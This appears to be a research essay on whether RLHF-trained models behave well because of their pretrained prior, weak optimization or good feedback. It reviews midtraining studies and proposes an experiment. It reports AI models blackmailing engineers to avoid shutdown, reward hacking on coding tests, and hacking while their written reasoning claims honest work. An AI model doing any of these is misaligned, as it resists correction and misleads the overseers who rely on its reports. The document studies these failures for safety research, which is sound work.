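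Near β = 0.1, raising reward by another 0.1 points adds about one nat of KL divergence. Because the variance of reward is never negative, reward and KL divergence both rise whenever β falls, so a sweep of β moves them together along a single curve. Plotting behaviour along that curve cannot show which of them caused a change. Real runs stray from the curve because they stop early and drift in ways that don't increase reward, and an experimenter can also deliberately move them off it.

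If the feedback itself was good, behaviour should hold up at low β, even in a policy that has drifted a long way.

### What each explanation predicts

| Design | Pretrained prior | Weak optimization | Good feedback | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal drift, reached with different β and training lengths | Same behaviour | Worse where the proxy reward is higher | Good in all runs | One set of runs, on answer quality |
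| Equal gain in proxy reward, at different drift | Worse at larger drift | Same behaviour | Good in all runs | One comparison, on answer quality |
| Drift that brings no reward | Worse as drift grows | No change | No clear prediction | Almost empty |
| Strong optimization of a sound reward at β = 0 | Worse as drift grows | No decline, since there are few errors to expose | Stays good | Suggestive, but rarely with drift measured |
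| Same β and starting model, different reference model | Behaviour follows the reference | Little change | Little change | Indirect |
| Different pretraining data, identical later training | A lasting gap | A gap that closes as training gets stronger | A gap that closes wherever the feedback covers the behaviour | Several experiments, in conflict |

When the reward is sound, a model could behave well because of weak optimization or because of good feedback. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs a reward with a known flaw. If the model exploits the flaw after heavy training but not after light training, its good behaviour after light training came from weak optimization.

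Gao and colleagues supply the evidence for the top two rows, and their results support opposite conclusions. Among their PPO runs, drift predicted gold reward regardless of the penalty. When they compared PPO with best-of-n, proxy reward predicted gold reward better than drift did. The share of drift that doesn't increase reward may be fairly constant within one method, which would make drift look like the cause. Both comparisons measured the average quality of answers, so they are weak tests of conduct.

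The cleanest test of the prior explanation is to study unrewarded drift, which hardly anyone has tried. One could reward a policy for a harmless habit, such as reasoning in German, until it had drifted as far from its starting point as a policy trained on the reward under study, and then test both for misconduct. The closest existing experiment is the UK AISI baseline with the shortcuts disabled. One small model in that baseline became slightly more misaligned without being able to cheat, but it was still earning some reward.

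There is more evidence on strong optimization of a sound reward. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. Scores improved across dozens of benchmarks of aligned behaviour, including in domains outside the training set, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This is what we would expect if good feedback can teach good conduct. It would count against the pretrained-prior explanation only if the policies had also moved far from their starting point.

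### Swapping the reference model

Changing the reference while keeping the starting model fixed would separate the prior's contribution from the reward's. Suppose every reply of one kind, such as praise for a bad plan, scores Δr points more than every other reply. The reweighting formula then gives the log odds of that kind of reply as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

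The log-odds of praise form a straight line when plotted against 1/β. The reference model sets the intercept and the reward sets the slope, so two reference models with the same reward should give parallel lines. The table compares the earlier model, which praises the bad plan 10% of the time, with a deliberately corrupted one that praises it half of the time. Praise earns one extra point of reward for both models.

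| β | Ordinary reference (10%) | Corrupted reference (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 99.995% |

The log odds differ by 2.2 in every row, but the difference in behaviour nearly disappears when β falls to 0.1. A better prior has the same effect as a reward correction of 2.2β points, so it matters a great deal when the penalty is strong and hardly at all when it is weak.

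Both runs have to start from the same weights, or it would be unclear whether the trait came from the penalty or from the starting weights. The reference resets that Ackermann and colleagues tested come closest to this design, because they hold β fixed while the reference moves away from the pretrained model. Summaries got better, which suggests that the original reference was not what kept them good. But each new reference was a recent policy that had already been trained on the same reward. Swapping the reference between the base model, the SFT model and a corrupted model would test much more directly whether a policy gets its behavior from its reference.

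### Changing what the model read

The most direct way to test whether pretraining explains good behaviour is to change the pretraining data and keep everything afterwards the same. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) did this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

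The test consisted of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in one set of questions but not those in another. The table shows how often each base model picked the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios the documents covered | Scenarios they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
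| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When the system prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. This is the best evidence that a prior can persist through later training.

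After the same later training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that reading about bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. If so, the final behaviour depends on what the model learned to recognize as well as on what it was inclined to do, and the claim that a better prior gives a better assistant is too simple. The study ran only one seed of each model and used multiple-choice questions. It also did no reinforcement learning, so the weak-optimization explanation too predicts that a gap between the models would survive later training.

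OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, adds the missing reinforcement learning. Midtraining means training on selected documents after pretraining and before fine-tuning. OpenAI trained versions of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, the same amount about badly behaved AI, or neither. Each version then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions with checkable answers, with no safety training.

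On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. The versions trained on text about good AI and about bad AI scored about the same on five of seven chat tests, and each did better on one of the other two. Both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, the average scores did not differ significantly. This looks like the pretrained prior fading under stronger training, as the weak-optimization explanation predicts. OpenAI also suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

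The same runs also give evidence about optimizing a sound reward. Scores improved during reinforcement learning on every chat test except a blackmail scenario, although the rewards only checked whether answers were correct. This is hard to reconcile with the view that any movement away from the pretrained model worsens its conduct.

Anthropic's experience seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid shutdown. They concluded that its safety training was mostly chat, with almost no tool use, so when acting as an agent the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters in dramatic stories. One piece of evidence was that a Claude model misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training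 on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

These gains lasted through reinforcement learning, but the environments targeted harmlessness, so the reward pushed in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to hack in environments that reward hacking.

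In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested what happens when documents and training conflict. They wrote documents about a fictional world in which AIs assign crews to trading ships, following a charter of fair rules instead of picking the cheapest crew. A 110-billion-parameter model was trained on 190 million tokens of these documents, then on 8,192 worked examples in which the crew the charter required was also the cheapest, so the examples fit either motive. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

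The researchers then replaced 164 examples, 2% of the set, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, and the model followed the charter 13% of the time. It still knew the rules and endorsed them about as readily in ordinary conversation, so a chat test would have missed the change. In a smaller model, the charter documents gave an advantage over a control model of 34% after supervised training, but 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most conditions had a single seed, and 190 million tokens about a fictional shipping charter give a much shallower prior than ordinary pretraining on human text.

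These experiments suggest that the pretrained prior determines behavior that feedback leaves unspecified, and that even sparse feedback overrides the prior on the behavior it covers. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of the prior's influence. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. An earlier Anthropic study found that training on documents for or against reward hacking changed how often models hacked, and that the change often lasted through further training.

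The effect is also fragile. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used training documents to teach a 120-billion-parameter model that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a context marked by an invented token. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice with the token present. Without the token, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model given the same fine-tuning but not the documents. The result did not hold reliably at 30 or 550 billion parameters.

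It may also matter when in pretraining the model sees the documents. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short reflections on values into about 10% of the pretraining documents for a 3-billion-parameter model. One version was trained on the reflections throughout 500 billion tokens, and another was trained on them only at the end. After identical supervised fine-tuning, only the first version chose better actions in moral dilemmas that training had not targeted. Its advantage over the second version on risky choices was about 4 points in a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens and 19 points in this one. Adding the reflections only at the end was enough for the model to resist jailbreaks.

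Tice and colleagues found a much smaller difference. After fine-tuning, models made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time when the documents were spread throughout training and 15.2% when they were added only at the very end. However, their scenarios closely resembled their documents, while Minder and colleagues' dilemmas did not resemble the reflections, so late documents may teach particular answers while early ones also affect behavior in less similar situations. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so most groups can only test the prior by adding documents late, and a null result from such a test would not show that pretraining is irrelevant.

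### A feasible experiment

A useful experiment would combine several of these designs on one open model. Olmo 3 7B is a good choice because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. The coding environments that Golechha and colleagues published can supply the reward, since an experimenter can open or close their shortcuts without changing anything else.

The experiment needs two starting models. Both begin as the Olmo base model. One reads 300 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, and the other reads the same amount of ordinary text. Both then have the same supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning lasts 800 steps in every run, with these conditions:

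| Group of runs | Reward | β | Reference model | Runs (two starting models, three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main grid | Coding tasks, shortcuts open or closed | 0, 0.02, 0.1, 0.5 | Starting model | 48 |
| Harmless drift | One point for reasoning in German | 0 | Starting model | 6 |
| Corrupted reference | Coding tasks, shortcuts closed | 0.5 | Copy of the starting model, fine-tuned to cheat on a tenth of its attempts | 6 |

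About half of the coding problems should be ones that the starting models sometimes solve honestly, so that policies trained with the shortcuts closed also drift. The code should subtract the penalty from the reward so that the penalty restrains drift. With a corrupted reference and closed shortcuts, cheating earns no reward, so if a policy starts cheating, the penalty is probably pulling it toward its reference.

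Every ten steps, the experimenters save a checkpoint and record its proxy reward and its drift from the starting model. They should measure drift on both the training prompts and the test prompts, since the penalty acts only on the training prompts. With that many checkpoints, they can find pairs with equal drift and different proxy rewards, and pairs with equal proxy rewards and different drift, without extra training.

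The main measure is the average rate of misconduct in three tests unrelated to coding: disrupting a monitor, blaming a colleague, and dropping a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Each test uses 1,000 replies per checkpoint. The judge should grade what the policy does, not how it explains itself, because Golechha and colleagues found that the penalty sometimes produced models that hacked while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The experimenters should also run hidden tests on the code to see whether the policy is improving at the task.

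Three seeds per condition are the minimum. The gap between Golechha and colleagues' two seeds of one Olmo model suggests that overall misalignment scores vary by about two points between seeds. If so, comparing three runs with three others could detect a gap of about five points but not a gap of one.

The researchers should fix the rule for describing the curve before they see any results. For each run, they divide the range of drift, on a square-root scale, into ten equal intervals and evaluate the checkpoints at the boundaries. Then:

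- A decline is absent if misconduct rises by less than five points in all three seeds and each policy has drifted at least 5 nats. A run that drifted less counts as no test.
- A decline is abrupt if misconduct rises by at least ten points and two-thirds of the rise falls within a single interval, in at least two seeds.
- A decline is smooth if misconduct rises by at least ten points in two or more seeds and no interval accounts for more than a third of the rise.
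- Anything else is undecided, and the experimenters add seeds.

If the decline were steady, each interval would contain a tenth of the rise. With 1,000 replies per checkpoint, sampling error would rarely make a steady ten-point rise look abrupt. The horizontal axis has to be drift, not β, for the reason the three-reply example showed.

If the prior explains good behaviour, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI should behave better than the other throughout training, and misconduct should also rise in the runs rewarded for German. If weak optimization explains it, misconduct should rise only where the shortcuts are open and only after the policy has found them, and by then the gap between the two starting models should have closed. If good feedback explains it, both starting models should behave well whenever the shortcuts are closed, however far the policy drifts.

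I would guess that the result would be mixed, with the documents mattering most in the monitor and colleague scenarios, where the coding reward never applies. The size of each effect would still show which one to worry about as training gets heavier.

### Objections

The pretrained prior and the reward are complementary explanations, since their terms add in the log-odds formula and an account of RLHF needs both. Estimating them separately is useful because they behave differently as developers scale up. The prior's term stays fixed, while the reward's term grows as β falls. A model whose good conduct depends on the prior can therefore lose it with more of the same training, while good conduct that depends on sound feedback should persist.

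A more damaging objection concerns rare behaviour, which a small average KL divergence can hide. Suppose a policy raises the rate of one kind of bad reply from one in a million to one in a thousand and otherwise leaves the reference model's behaviour alone. This adds

$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{0.000001}+0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{0.999999}\approx 0.006\ \text{nats}$$

No experiment would detect a KL increase of 0.006 nats, but that is enough for an assistant that answers a million questions a day to go from one bad reply a day to a thousand. The behavioural tests might miss the change too, because even if 3,000 replies contain no bad ones, the true rate could still be as high as one in a thousand.

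This objection defeats any claim that small drift means safe behaviour, and the experiment above would not answer it, but experimenters can narrow it. When a policy produces a bad reply, they can calculate how likely the starting model was to write exactly that reply. This shows how much training raised the reply's probability, without drawing a million samples from the starting model. They can also report the largest such increases alongside the average. And they can test situations where motives conflict, since Baines and colleagues' model looked unchanged until it had to choose between fairness and price. These steps would still miss a behaviour that nobody thinks to look for and that never appears in the samples.

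Finally, to be worth testing, the explanation has to specify which part of the prior produces good conduct and predict what happens when someone changes that part. A defender of the prior might argue more broadly that any policy able to speak must still be close to human text, so every well-behaved assistant confirms the explanation. That claim is nearly impossible to refute and explains very little, because a fluent policy can still behave badly. The policy produced by the sign-flip bug wrote fluent prose and behaved as badly as its instructions allowed. A controlled comparison by Tice and colleagues supports the same point. Their models' benchmark scores after fine-tuning were within about four points of one another on average, so all of them had kept the general abilities that come from pretraining. The models differed in the small share of their training data that concerned AI, and among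 the base models that was enough to move misaligned choices from 9% to 51%.
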